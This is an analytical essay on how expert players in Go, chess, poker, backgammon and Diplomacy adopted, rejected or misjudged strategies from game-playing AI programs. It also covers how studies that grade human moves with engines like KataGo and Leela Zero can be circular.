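In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki and treat them as the norm. The 2019 count offers some support, but its sixth-ranked move, played about once in 17 games, is a diagonal move named after Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master. One player in the forum discussion explains that it was returning to favour because AIs tend to prefer it. Programs can change expert practice by reviving old human ideas as well as by adding new ones.

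### Chess: the rook's pawn and the long-term sacrifice

Chess players have always sacrificed material for an attack, but they expect the attack to produce something soon. By 2017 strong engines had made many players doubt even these sacrifices. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, told Pai (2019) that players had learned from two decades of engine analysis to dismiss such attacks as things that "will never work". Engines had already partly shaped how experts played, and those engines had weaknesses of their own.

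AlphaZero learned chess in about nine hours of self-play. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). It often gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, for advantages that helped it only much later. It also often pushed the rook's pawn, the one at the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. If White gets this pawn to h6 while Black's king is on g8, the king can't move to g7 and may stay shut in for the rest of the game. Sadler had regarded restricting the king in this way as incidental, but AlphaZero made it central to its strategy.

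The program did learn what pieces are worth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested how well familiar chess concepts predicted the network's evaluations at different stages of training. Material dominated early, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. As with the joseki in Go, AlphaZero started close to the human rule of thumb and then moved away from it.

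The match against Stockfish could have been misleading if AlphaZero had only found a weakness of that engine. DeepMind therefore played further matches from common human openings, from positions used in a computer championship, against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero won them all. These tests rule out a trick that works in only one opening, but every opponent was a version of Stockfish from before it switched to a neural network. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*, says that the older engines sometimes failed to see the slow, long-term dangers that AlphaZero's style creates. Some of its winning margin may therefore have been specific to the opponent. Newer engines, including the neural-network Stockfish, value the rook's pawn advance much more than the older ones did.

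Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan, an English women's international master, turned the games into ideas that people could use. For their book *Game Changer*, published in January 2019, they had access to DeepMind's team and to far more games than the company had released. Nielsen (2019) describes in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* how Sadler and Regan formed hypotheses about AlphaZero's play and asked for experiments to confirm or refute them. For example, Stockfish doesn't choose the Grünfeld Defence as Black, so DeepMind forced the opening moves to see how AlphaZero would play against it. In the resulting model game, White pushed the rook's pawn to h6 and won even with the queens off the board.

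One of the book's statistics is harder to interpret. AlphaZero's king tends to have more free squares around it than a traditional engine's king. Nielsen points out that this is bound to be true late in the game, because AlphaZero usually wins and a checkmated king has no free squares. The opening figures are more informative, since they come before either side is winning.

Peter Heine Nielsen led the analytical team of Magnus Carlsen, the world champion. In June 2019, in Stavanger, Carlsen played White against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, who chose the Grünfeld. The game followed AlphaZero's favourite line, in which White puts pawns on d4 and e4, the players exchange knights on c3, and White brings a bishop to e3 on move 7. By the end of move 10, Black had castled, attacked White's centre with a pawn on c5 and brought the queen to a5. Letters name the board's columns from White's left to right,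 and numbers count the rows from White's side. Black's king was now on g8, behind a bishop on g7.

| Move | White | Black | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | castles | queen takes pawn on a2 | Black is a pawn ahead |
| 12 | knight to d2 | queen back to a5 | Black keeps the extra pawn |
| 13 | rook's pawn to h4 | pawn to b5 | White starts the advance |
| 14 | rook's pawn to h5 | bishop to b7 | White's pawn attacks the pawn on g6 |
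| 15 | rook's pawn to h6 | bishop from g7 to h8 | White's pawn drives the bishop into the corner |
| 16 | pawn to e5 | | White closes the bishop's diagonal |

After White's 16th move, Black's king has no legal move. Its own rook, bishop and pawns occupy every neighbouring square except g7, which White's pawn on h6 controls. The bishop on h8 can move only to squares where a white pawn can capture it. Black is a pawn ahead in material and White has no immediate threat, but Nielsen calls Black strategically lost because White can take its time bringing up more pieces while two of Black's pieces hardly take part.

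Mamedyarov escaped with a draw after 46 moves. Several of Nielsen's other examples are equally mixed evidence. Carlsen beat Alexander Grischuk with the same opening at the same tournament, and later beat Maxim Matlakov with a pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero had played against Stockfish. But Nielsen concedes that Black was objectively fine in the middle of the Matlakov game, before Matlakov ran short of time and made a mistake. Against Wesley So, Carlsen used a pawn sacrifice from one of AlphaZero's training games. DeepMind had forced the position that preceded the sacrifice, so AlphaZero had only found the best move in an opening it would have avoided. Readers who see a program play a good move can easily assume that it would also have chosen the position.

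Carlsen said in Stavanger that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Doknjas says that the Grünfeld lines with the rook's pawn advance became much more popular from 2019, as top players came to rely on neural-network engines, but that the advance was "not at all new". Sadler and Regan found close human parallels to AlphaZero's play in a rapid game by Garry Kasparov and in the attacks of Judit Polgár. Mikhail Botvinnik, the world champion of the 1950s, had closed the centre to play on the flanks in much the same way. AlphaZero's games showed that these older ideas work in many more positions than experts had thought, and that a player can aim for them from the opening.

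### Poker: bets far larger than the pot

Poker players usually size their bets relative to the pot, the money already staked on the hand. Noam Brown, who developed Libratus, says that with $100 in the pot, people would bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet up to about $10,000.

Whether an overbet is sound depends on the mix of strong hands and bluffs behind it. Take an invented last round of betting with 100 dollars in the pot. In 20 deals out of 100 the first player holds an unbeatable hand, and in the other 80 a worthless one. The opponent always holds something in between, which beats only a bluff. The opponent who calls a bet of B, with P in the pot, wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. Calling and folding are therefore equally good for the opponent when

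number of bluffs × (P + B) = number of strong hands × B.

For a bet of 100 dollars, the equation gives 10 bluffs for the 20 strong hands. If the opponent always folds, the first player wins the pot 30 times, or 3,000 dollars. If the opponent always calls, the strong hands win 20 × 200 = 4,000 dollars and the bluffs lose 10 × 100 = 1,000, for the same total of 3,000. For a bet of 900 dollars, the equation gives 18 bluffs, and the first player wins 3,800 dollars whether the opponent always calls or always folds. The larger bet earns more because the first player can bluff more often without the opponent being able to exploit it.

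The bet works poorly with the wrong mix of strong hands and bluffs. A player who bets 900 dollars with the 20 strong hands and 40 bluffs loses 16,000 dollars to an opponent who always calls. A player who makes the bet only with the strong hands wins just 2,000 dollars, because the opponent learns to fold. Experts had watched bad players overbet with poor mixes and had blamed the size of the bet.

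Brown recalls professionals holding the second-best possible hand and thinking for five minutes about whether to call, which he took as a sign that Libratus was playing well. In the example above, a balanced bet does make calling and folding equally good for the opponent, but hesitation is weak evidence on its own because people also hesitate over unfamiliar bad moves. The match result is stronger evidence, because the professionals could check the nightly logs of Libratus's hands for too many or too few bluffs and adjust the next day, yet they still lost. The arithmetic supports the same conclusion and doesn't rely on any program, so the evidence for overbets is the most independent in these four games.

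The professionals said after the match that overbetting was one of the main things they would do more. Brown reports that it has since become much more popular in high-stakes poker, but he gives no figures for how often players use it.

### What adoption is worth as evidence

A professional who copies a program's strategy risks money and reputation. Ke Jie's opponents could study his last game before the next one, and Carlsen's rivals could buy the same book. A strategy that loses badly won't last long against opponents with so much reason to refute it. An exploit of one program's weakness should fail especially quickly, because human opponents are unlikely to share that weakness.

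Competition is much worse at exposing small errors. Backgammon players kept slotting with 4-1 for decades while playing for money, although Robertie says it was wrong by a substantial margin. Results seemed to support the slotters, since they beat the older generation and became the stars of the game. But they were also better at constructing blocks and handling complex positions, and those skills could have made up for a slightly bad opening. The same problem affects any idea that spreads because a champion wins with it.

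Experts also defer to authority. Robertie recalls many players switching to the split at once, "figuring that if a computer said it was right, it must be right." Players had deferred to strong humans in the same way. Beheim describes a Go move that was gaining popularity around 1990 and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Go players' choices also depend partly on how popular a move is, even after accounting for how well it performs.

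*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) looked for similar influences in five decades of high-level games. Players' choices depended on how common a move was and on whether the very best players used it, but for many openings the move's win rate had no strong effect. Players often avoided popular moves because opponents prepare for them, so a new move has a temporary advantage regardless of its quality. In backgammon, rollouts rated a formerly ridiculed way of playing an opening 6-4 about equal to the usual plays, and Woolsey recommended it partly because the opponent probably wouldn't know it.

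An overseer can better tell whether an idea is good or just fashionable by looking at what adopters do with it than by counting them. Robertie's explanation of the slot depends on where the other checker lands, so players can use it to decide when to split, and stronger programs could check it roll by roll. Li Zhe's theory of the 3-3 invasion led him to play it earlier than AlphaGo had against the professionals, and his opponents could test that. Players who copy a move without such a reason add very little evidence, however many they are, because they all rely on the same program. Those who split with a 2-1 because TD-Gammon did had no protection against its weakness in back games, and when later programs ranked the plays differently, they all turned out to have made the same small mistake.

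## Machine moves that experts rejected or could not use

Experts can be wrong to reject a program's moves as well as to copy them. They may reject a move because the program had a slightly different goal from theirs, because it misjudged the position, or because the move works only for a player who can calculate as well as the program. An overseer who treats every rejection as a sign of an artifact will discard good strategies.

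### Giving away points in Go

A Go program that learns only from wins and losses, as AlphaGo did, tends to give up points for safety once it is ahead. For example, it will choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by 1 point over a move with a 97% chance of winning by 10 points.

If the aim is to win and both estimates are accurate, the safe move is the right choice. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) observes that strong human players of many strategy games also prefer simple options when winning and complications when losing. But people also use Go programs to learn good play, and for that purpose the chance of winning is only a proxy. A student who copies the safe move gives up nine points for an extra 2% chance of winning, which the program estimated for its own play.

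The student may not get that extra chance. Suppose the student's and opponent's later mistakes cancel out on average but shift the result with a standard deviation of 5 points. The student would then keep a 1-point lead about 58% of the time and a 10-point lead about 98%. After including the risk the program estimated for each move, the student wins about 57% of games after the safe move and 95% after the sharper one. Under these assumptions, a teacher is right to reject the safe move for the student, even though it is the better move for the program.

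KataGo chooses differently because it also tries to win by more. It gives a win a value of +1 and a loss a value of −1, and then adds a score bonus:

bonus = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b).

Here x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the network's expected margin at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. The weight c was 0.4 for most of KataGo's main training run. The bonus is positive if the program does better than expected and negative if it does worse. The table shows the choice between the two moves when the expected margin is 5 points, ignoring the spread of possible scores.

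| Move | Chance of winning | Value from winning | Margin | Score bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 0.98 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.93 |
| Sharper | 97% | 0.94 | 10 | +0.07 | 1.01 |

KataGo therefore plays the sharper move. In this example, it would do so for the nine extra points even if its chance of winning were as low as 93%. Points far beyond the margin it expects add much less to the total, because the arctangent flattens out. Raising the margin from 40 to 49 adds only 0.02, so risking a loss for an enormous win gains little.

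Wu added the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. It probably makes the program's moves look more sensible to people by moving the program slightly away from the true objective of the game. If the estimates in the table are right, the safe move is more likely to win. An overseer who chooses between programs by expert approval may therefore choose the weaker one.

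Some moves also depend on the exact scoring rules. Suppose Black can either finish 7 points ahead on the board for certain or gamble on a line that finishes 9 points ahead with probability 60% and 3 points ahead otherwise. With a komi of 7.5 points for White, the certain line loses by half a point, so Black has to gamble. With a komi of 6.5, the certain line wins by half a point, while the gamble would lose 40% of the time. An expert who learned under the smaller komi could easily mistake a necessary gamble for recklessness.

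A program that has only played with one komi is a poor guide to this. Wu notes that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go had fixed rules and board sizes. KataGo's training games used many values of komi, mostly close to 7 but occasionally far from it, and varied the rules on repeated positions and on capturing one's own stones. An overseer can run KataGo on the same position under several values of komi. If its choice changes at the value where the certain line starts to lose, the odd move was a response to the score and not a discovery about the shape of the stones.

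### Chess evaluations that turned out wrong

In other cases the engine is mistaken. Doknjas's *The AI Revolution in Chess* begins with grandmaster Alexander Grischuk's win over Hikaru Nakamura in Moscow in 2019. Nakamura chose a line that older engines favoured for Black because it wins a pawn. In return, White gets more active pieces and chances to harass Black's queen, but no immediate way to break through. Grischuk found that the computer gave "conflicting evidence" about such positions, but he was sure that White could cause Black serious problems. On move 22 he made a quiet king move, then gained space on that side of the board with his pawns and gradually took squares away from the queen.

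Grischuk's win is weaker evidence than it seems, because Doknjas points out that his 25th move was inaccurate and that Nakamura could have reached a satisfactory position with the right reply. Two computer games from 2019 are better evidence. In both, the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero reached a crushing position as White against an older version of Stockfish defending the same line. So an older engine could not hold a type of position that older engines had recommended. Grischuk's judgement adds little independent support, since Doknjas thinks neural-network engines had clearly influenced both the preparation and the play.

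A deeper search overturns an evaluation most convincingly when it reaches a result fixed by the rules, such as checkmate. It helps less if every line still ends in an estimate. White's advantage against Nakamura took so long to build up that the old engines' estimates missed it. Doknjas attributes such errors to the limits of move-by-move calculation.

An endgame tablebase stores the correct result, with best play, of every position that has only a few pieces, so it doesn't need estimates. Complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings. A computer builds one by working backwards from every possible checkmate. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.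 The results don't depend on any network, opponent or style of play, so a tablebase provides a highly independent test.

Tablebases are especially good at exposing fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can't win but can stop the stronger side from making progress. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, while Black has only a king, which has reached the corner square h8. The pawn has to promote on h8, which is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the king away. If White comes too close, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. An engine that counted only material would score the position +4 for White, 3 for the bishop and 1 for the pawn, but the tablebase shows a draw.

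Programmers long ago gave engines a special rule for that ending. But engines have scored bigger fortresses as wins too, and most of those have too many pieces for a tablebase. An overseer can test such a position by letting a strong engine play it out for both sides. If the evaluation stays at +4 for fifty moves while neither side captures anything or moves a pawn, the game is a draw under the rules and the evaluation was probably wrong, though the engine may have missed a winning plan.

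Experts have been wrong about fortresses too. For more than a century, chess writers believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from one particular set-up. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson solved the ending and showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. If a program had manoeuvred for sixty moves in that ending a few years earlier, most experts would have thought it was making aimless moves in a drawn position.

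### Moves that are too hard to follow up

A player can believe an engine's evaluation and still be right to play a different move. *But Does It Actually Work* (Watson, 2022), a review of books by Doknjas and Sadler, describes how an engine gives up material for a very distant advantage. The engine first works out what happens if the opponent gives material back or simplifies the position. A human who can't work that out imagines pitfalls far into the game and decides that the "probability of success is too low to make the sacrifice practical." For example, if a sacrifice needs ten accurate moves in a row and the player has a 90% chance of finding each one, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time.

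Watson cites a 2020 engine game in which Black gave up the queen for a rook and two pawns and eventually drew. Sadler spends more than a column analyzing one position from the game and admits to not fully understanding one of Black's later rook moves. Watson doubts that admiring such moves helps anyone play better, because they work only because of dozens of small details.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure this difficulty. The study takes the engine's best line for the next eight half-moves, four by each side. At each half-move, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. The player is assumed to find the better of the two with probability

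p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ describes how small a difference the player can notice. Barthelemy sets it to 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The entropy of the line is

S = −Σ log₂ p,

added up over the eight half-moves. It is 0 if every best move is obvious and 8 if every choice is a coin toss. Barthelemy treats lines above 4 as hard for people to handle.

If a line requires eight moves and every gap is 20 centipawns (a fifth of a pawn), an expert has an 88% chance of finding each move and a 36% chance of finding all eight, so the entropy is about 1.5. A beginner has a 55% chance of finding each move and less than a 1% chance of finding all eight, so the entropy is 6.9.

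Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using Stockfish's evaluations. With the beginners' setting, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 throughout the game. With the experts' setting, it started at around 4, fell in the middle of the game and rose again towards the end. Entropy for experts most often exceeded 4 in positions that Stockfish rated within a pawn of equality, which made up 64% of the total. For beginners and intermediate players, high entropy was common even when one side was several pawns ahead. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for human players.

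That conclusion is plausible, but the study only weakly supports it. No beginners took part, since the games came from the world's top players and the skill levels are only values of Δ₀. A more serious problem is that entropy measures how close the choices are, not how much a wrong choice would hurt the player. Two equally good moves add a full bit to the entropy, even though either is safe to play. For a beginner, a gap of a whole pawn between two moves adds only 0.45 bits, but the beginner chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses the value of a pawn. This may partly explain why experts' lines look so difficult in level positions, where several moves are often about equally good. An overseer would learn more from having people play the engine's line against strong opponents.

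In the 2020–21 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, Wang Hao played a set-up as Black against Anish Giri that engines confirmed was sound. But according to Doknjas, Black had trouble finding a useful plan, and Wang tried to equalise at once with a pawn advance on move 17 and lost. The evaluation was correct for a player who could wait patiently while White built up pressure. Doknjas writes that engines can't convey that a position is "hanging by a thread", and the book's last chapter, "Cautionary Tales", covers the dangers that engines have posed for top players.

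TechSpot reports that some players who grew up with engines now use this difficulty against their opponents, deliberately choosing slightly inferior lines that are unfamiliar and awkward to meet. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move in a well-known opening that engines had long rated as flawed. The commentator Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think without prepared analysis and lost. A grandmaster who doesn't play an engine's first choice may therefore still agree completely with its evaluation.

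### Diplodocus and the German fleet

In Diplomacy, a game for seven players, a plan's success also depends on what the other players believe. Diplodocus's naval strategy for Germany relied on France not attacking the weak border between them. Experts had good reasons to avoid this strategy. *The German Navy*, an article for Diplomacy players, explains that England starts with two fleets to Germany's one and can pin a German fleet in its home waters by occupying the North Sea. Markus Zijlstra, whose account Dharna and colleagues print, adds that the fleets are little use for defence, so Germany stakes everything on conquering Scandinavia.

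*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program trained through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play. In a game that rewards cooperation, a program that practises only with copies of itself can learn conventions that no human shares. The team tested Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

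The seven players in each game share one point, so the average score is 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% across 50 games each, while DORA, a program that learned without human data, averaged 13%. The team warns that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The results also combine all seven countries, so they don't show how much the naval opening contributed. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which may have helped any plan that leaves a border open, since the neighbours had less time to attack.

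Three experts also judged the programs' games without knowing which program had played each one. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. So experts may rate a program's overall play highly even if it includes openings they would never choose.

Zijlstra adopted part of the strategy. When under attack, Zijlstra now fights for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of putting the home territories first. When playing Germany, Zijlstra also tries to ally with France from the start. Zijlstra says that fighting for the safe areas helped them match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. Zijlstra suspects that the full naval opening would raise an experienced player's average, but still doesn't play it because it feels "uncomfortably committal" and Zijlstra hates the thought of throwing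 away a game that would otherwise have gone very well.

An invented example shows how it can be reasonable both to suspect the naval opening and to refuse to use it. Suppose a cautious opening scores 20% in every game, while the naval opening scores 40% if France holds back and nothing if France attacks. If France holds back in seven games out of ten, the naval opening averages 28% but scores nothing in the other three. A player who wants consistent results may reasonably prefer the cautious opening. If French players learn to attack more often and hold back in only four games out of ten, the naval opening's average falls to 16%, and the cautious opening is then both more consistent and better on average. Before using such a plan, an overseer needs to know how often opponents misjudge it and how quickly they are likely to learn.

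### How much an expert's rejection shows

Experts will reject most artifacts, but they will also reject many discoveries, because both go against what they have learned. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 departures from expert practice are genuine discoveries and 80 are artifacts. If experts reject 72 of the artifacts and 14 of the discoveries, the probability that a rejected strategy is an artifact is 72 / (72 + 14), or about 84%, compared with 80% before the experts were asked.

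A rejection is much stronger evidence of an artifact if the expert names a reply that should defeat the move and the reply works when someone tries it. Suppose this happens with 40 of the 80 artifacts and one of the 20 genuine discoveries. The probability that such a strategy is an artifact is then 40/41, or about 98%.

Expert objections often fail this test. In one engine game that Watson discusses, White pushed the pawn in front of the castled king two squares, to g4. Watson, an international master who has liked such pawn moves for decades, writes that this one went against every instinct, because Black's pawn advance to f6 should break up White's centre and ruin the attack. In games between engines, Black did badly with that reply. One engine held the position as Black, but when the same engine played White, it found a win. An overseer should therefore have the players swap sides before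 deciding that a reply works.

A rejection also counts for more if the expert has tried the strategy and seen how the program follows it up, or if several experts independently raise the same specific objection. The rejection is more reliable if the experts didn't know the move came from a machine, since they may be prejudiced against machines or in awe of them. The overseer can also ask whether the expert would still object if only the average result mattered. Zijlstra's objection to the naval opening is mostly about risk, so it is little evidence that the opening is an artifact.

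## What the statistics of human play after AI show

Experts can adopt a weak move because it is fashionable or neglect a good one out of habit, so their choices are imperfect evidence of a move's quality. Statistics on thousands of games offer another kind of evidence. If most of what players learned from AI were artifacts, the players who learned it should not have improved. Go is a good test case because archives preserve every move of the major professional games. The rules also forbid players to consult a program during a game, so any gains from AI had to come from what they remembered.

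Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They conclude that professionals have made significantly better decisions since 2016–17, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and superhuman programs reached the public. The judge of those decisions was itself a Go program, so how much this finding helps an overseer depends on what "better" means.

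### How an engine grades a human move

Shin and colleagues used up to the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the human had played. The decision quality index is

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo expects to win 52% of games after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, about 58 billion in all.

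The team then estimated how the index changed from year to year, comparing each player only with the same player in other years. The estimates are fairly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then climb steeply. The flat stretch surprised the team, but this method leaves out any gain from a stronger generation replacing a weaker one, so the standard of Go may still have improved during those 66 years.

Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves so far different from any in the earlier record. If the first nine moves had been played before in the same order but the tenth made the sequence new, move 10 was the novel move. Their novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, or 50 in this example, so a higher index means the game diverged from earlier games sooner. The index tends to fall over time because a growing record leaves fewer sequences untried, but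 it rose sharply after AI arrived. By this definition, a familiar position reached through a new order of moves also counts as novel.

A regression relating the two measures estimates how the DQI differs after AI (0.598), how it differs for novel moves (−0.608), and how much more novel moves improved than ordinary ones (0.515). The table adds up these estimates, in percentage points of win rate relative to an ordinary move before AI.

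| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Professionals' novel moves improved by 1.113 points, almost twice as much as their ordinary moves. But they started so far behind that they were still slightly worse afterwards, by 0.093 points. Readers could easily misread the abstract's statement that novel decisions "became associated with higher decision quality" as meaning that novel moves are now better than ordinary ones.

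The numbers only weakly support the study's title, which credits novelty with the improvement. One move per game counts as novel, or about one in 60, and these moves directly account for roughly 3% of the measured gain. An early novel move may also have improved the moves that followed, which count as ordinary. The regression can't show this, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

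### Did the players just memorise?

A player who only repeats a program's moves from memory can't give an overseer a second opinion on them. Shin and colleagues therefore tested whether memorisation could explain their results.

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the team removed these, the remaining 60% still showed a similar rise in quality, so the gain didn't come only from exact matches with KataGo. But some of it could still come from memorisation, because professionals also studied with other programs, and a move memorised from one of those might be KataGo's second choice and score nearly 100.

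The next test used moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games differed from every earlier game, so nobody could have memorised the best move for the whole board. The quality of play still rose. This is better evidence against memorisation, although a new board can contain familiar parts. The early 3-3 invasion looks much the same in its corner whatever stones lie elsewhere, so a professional who has learned the AI's version can play it in an otherwise new game.

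Shin and colleagues also looked at the replies players made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices. These replies improved too, even though a memorised sequence is no use at that point. Players who study with an engine can look up answers to common departures, but they can't prepare for all of them.

Two further tests examined novelty. After AI, players made their first novel move earlier in the game, even when that move wasn't KataGo's choice. The team also added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the record, dated just before AI's arrival, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as original. The trend hardly changed. But at 60 moves a game, the added moves cover only about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what professionals could have seen in private study.

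Memorised sequences are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and players probably learned something they could use in new positions. The tests of quality don't establish whether what they learned is sound, because KataGo did the grading in all of them.

### Watching a program and studying with one

Shin, Kim and Kim had earlier asked, in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), what kind of access to AI helped players. They analysed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They graded the moves with Leela Zero, which became public in October 2017. Their Human-AI Gap is the difference in win rate that the DQI subtracts from 100, so a smaller gap means a better grade.

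After AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its moves, but the gap between their play and the AI's hardly changed for the next 19 months. It narrowed markedly once they had Leela Zero and the study tools built on it. The improvement was confined to the first 50 moves, and none was visible between moves 51 and 140. Ke Jie was already winning with the early 3-3 invasion in the spring of 2017, so professionals were copying a conspicuous idea before their general standard of play clearly rose.

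Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not just from its moves. "Reasoning" overstates what the tools display, since they show candidate moves, the continuations the program expects, and the win probability after any move the user tries, but don't explain why a move is good. But a player who wonders why the program left a stone that looks easy to capture can use the tool to attack it, see the program's answer, and find out which other stone makes the attack fail, instead of guessing from the game record. The tools also evaluated players' own games and supplied unlimited examples, and we can't tell from the study which of these benefits mattered.

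South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because professionals who were serving when the programs appeared had little time for Go and no powerful computer. After October 2017, the gap narrowed by 0.278 percentage points more for players with access than for those in the army (standard error 0.094). When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.076 points (standard error 0.133). A similar comparison from before AlphaGo found no significant effect of military service itself.

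This is good evidence that access to the programs changed how people played, but weaker evidence that seeing the programs' moves alone had no effect. The earlier estimate is compatible with anything from a narrowing of 0.34 points to a widening of 0.18, a range that includes the later figure. The evidence for a difference between the two periods is mostly the timing of the overall trend.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in a wider group, 1,241 professionals from several countries. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when an update made Leela, an earlier program by the same developer, the first public program to surpass the best humans. Before then, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points of win probability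 per opening move compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The gain was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the update and grew by roughly 0.1 points each quarter, which is consistent with gradual learning. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, probably because they used the programs more, though Choi and colleagues had no records of who used them.

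### The circularity of grading humans by AI

All three studies use a program to grade people who had been learning from programs. If players start choosing moves that engines rate highly, their grades will go up whether or not they have become harder to beat.

The engine's estimate for a move is the player's real chance of winning after it plus some error. When a player switches from an old move to a new one,

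measured gain = real gain + (error on the new move − error on the old move).

Suppose two moves each give a professional an even chance of winning, but the engine rates the first at 51% and the second at 48%. A player who switches from the second to the first gains 3 points of measured quality but wins no more games. Such errors may not cancel out across many moves, because players adopt the moves that engines rate highly, and those include a disproportionate number that engines overrate. For human players, the overrated moves also include ones that are good for a program but too hard for a person to follow up. An engine's rating is a proxy for strength, so people who train on it can raise their measured quality without getting stronger, just as a policy trained on a proxy can.

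Leela Zero's grades for players' moves rose clearly once players could train with it, but both learning and imitation would produce that rise. Choi and colleagues found that players' moves matched the program's first choice more often after 2017, and they take this as confirmation that the players learned from AI. The increase in matches shows where the moves came from, but it doesn't measure how good they are.

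Shin, Kim and Kim tried to validate their measure with a case of cheating from September 2020, when a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program in an online match. Her average gap in that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches. The measure detects a player who is copying an AI, but this also makes it hard to interpret when honest players start to resemble AIs.

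The other check compared winners with losers. Across roughly the first 150 moves of a game, winners' moves had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers' moves 3.88. The grades are therefore related to winning, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because every point of win probability that one player gives away goes to the other. If each player makes about 75 moves and the winner loses 0.45 points less on each, Leela Zero's estimate of the winner's chances rises by about 34 points, from 50% to about 84%. So the check mainly confirms that Leela Zero can usually tell by move 150 who is ahead, and it doesn't show that Leela Zero is right about a strange move at move 10.

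The studies agree even though one used KataGo and the others used Leela Zero, which is somewhat reassuring. But both programs are neural networks trained through self-play, and professionals have studied with both.

Resemblance to AI play and playing strength also do not always go together. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call strategic tension, the extent to which the fate of one area of the board depends on others. KataGo first predicts who will end up owning each point. The researchers then add a stone at random, many times over, and record which groups and contested areas change together. They put the strengths of these links in a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue, a number that grows when many areas are strongly linked.

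Tension in professional games has risen nearly to the level in Leela Zero's games. But more tension doesn't in itself mean better play. Random moves produce the most tension for most of the game, and among humans tension falls from novices to masters. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues describe the programs of that time as no better than human amateurs, so professionals probably had little to learn from them. Some of the change that looks like AI's influence may have started for other reasons.

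### Results between humans, and an unrelated grader

Two kinds of measure avoid the circularity of grading players with the same AI they learned from. One is the results of games between people who have learned from AI and people who haven't. The other is a grade from an engine that works on different principles and wasn't used in the teaching.

In Go, it is hardly possible to have a program without deep neural networks grade professionals' moves. The older programs of this kind have ratings below 2,000 on the scale that Choi and colleagues cite, against about 3,800 for the best humans, so they are far too weak. Comparing how often players win is more practical. Shin, Kim and Kim had the results of 30,995 matches and a group of players in the army without access to AI, but they used Leela Zero's grades instead of wins to compare this group with players who had access.

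In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka used both measures to study much earlier machines. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unobtainable in the Soviet Union until about 1989. If training with them helped, Western players should have gained on Soviet players after 1977 and lost that advantage after 1989.

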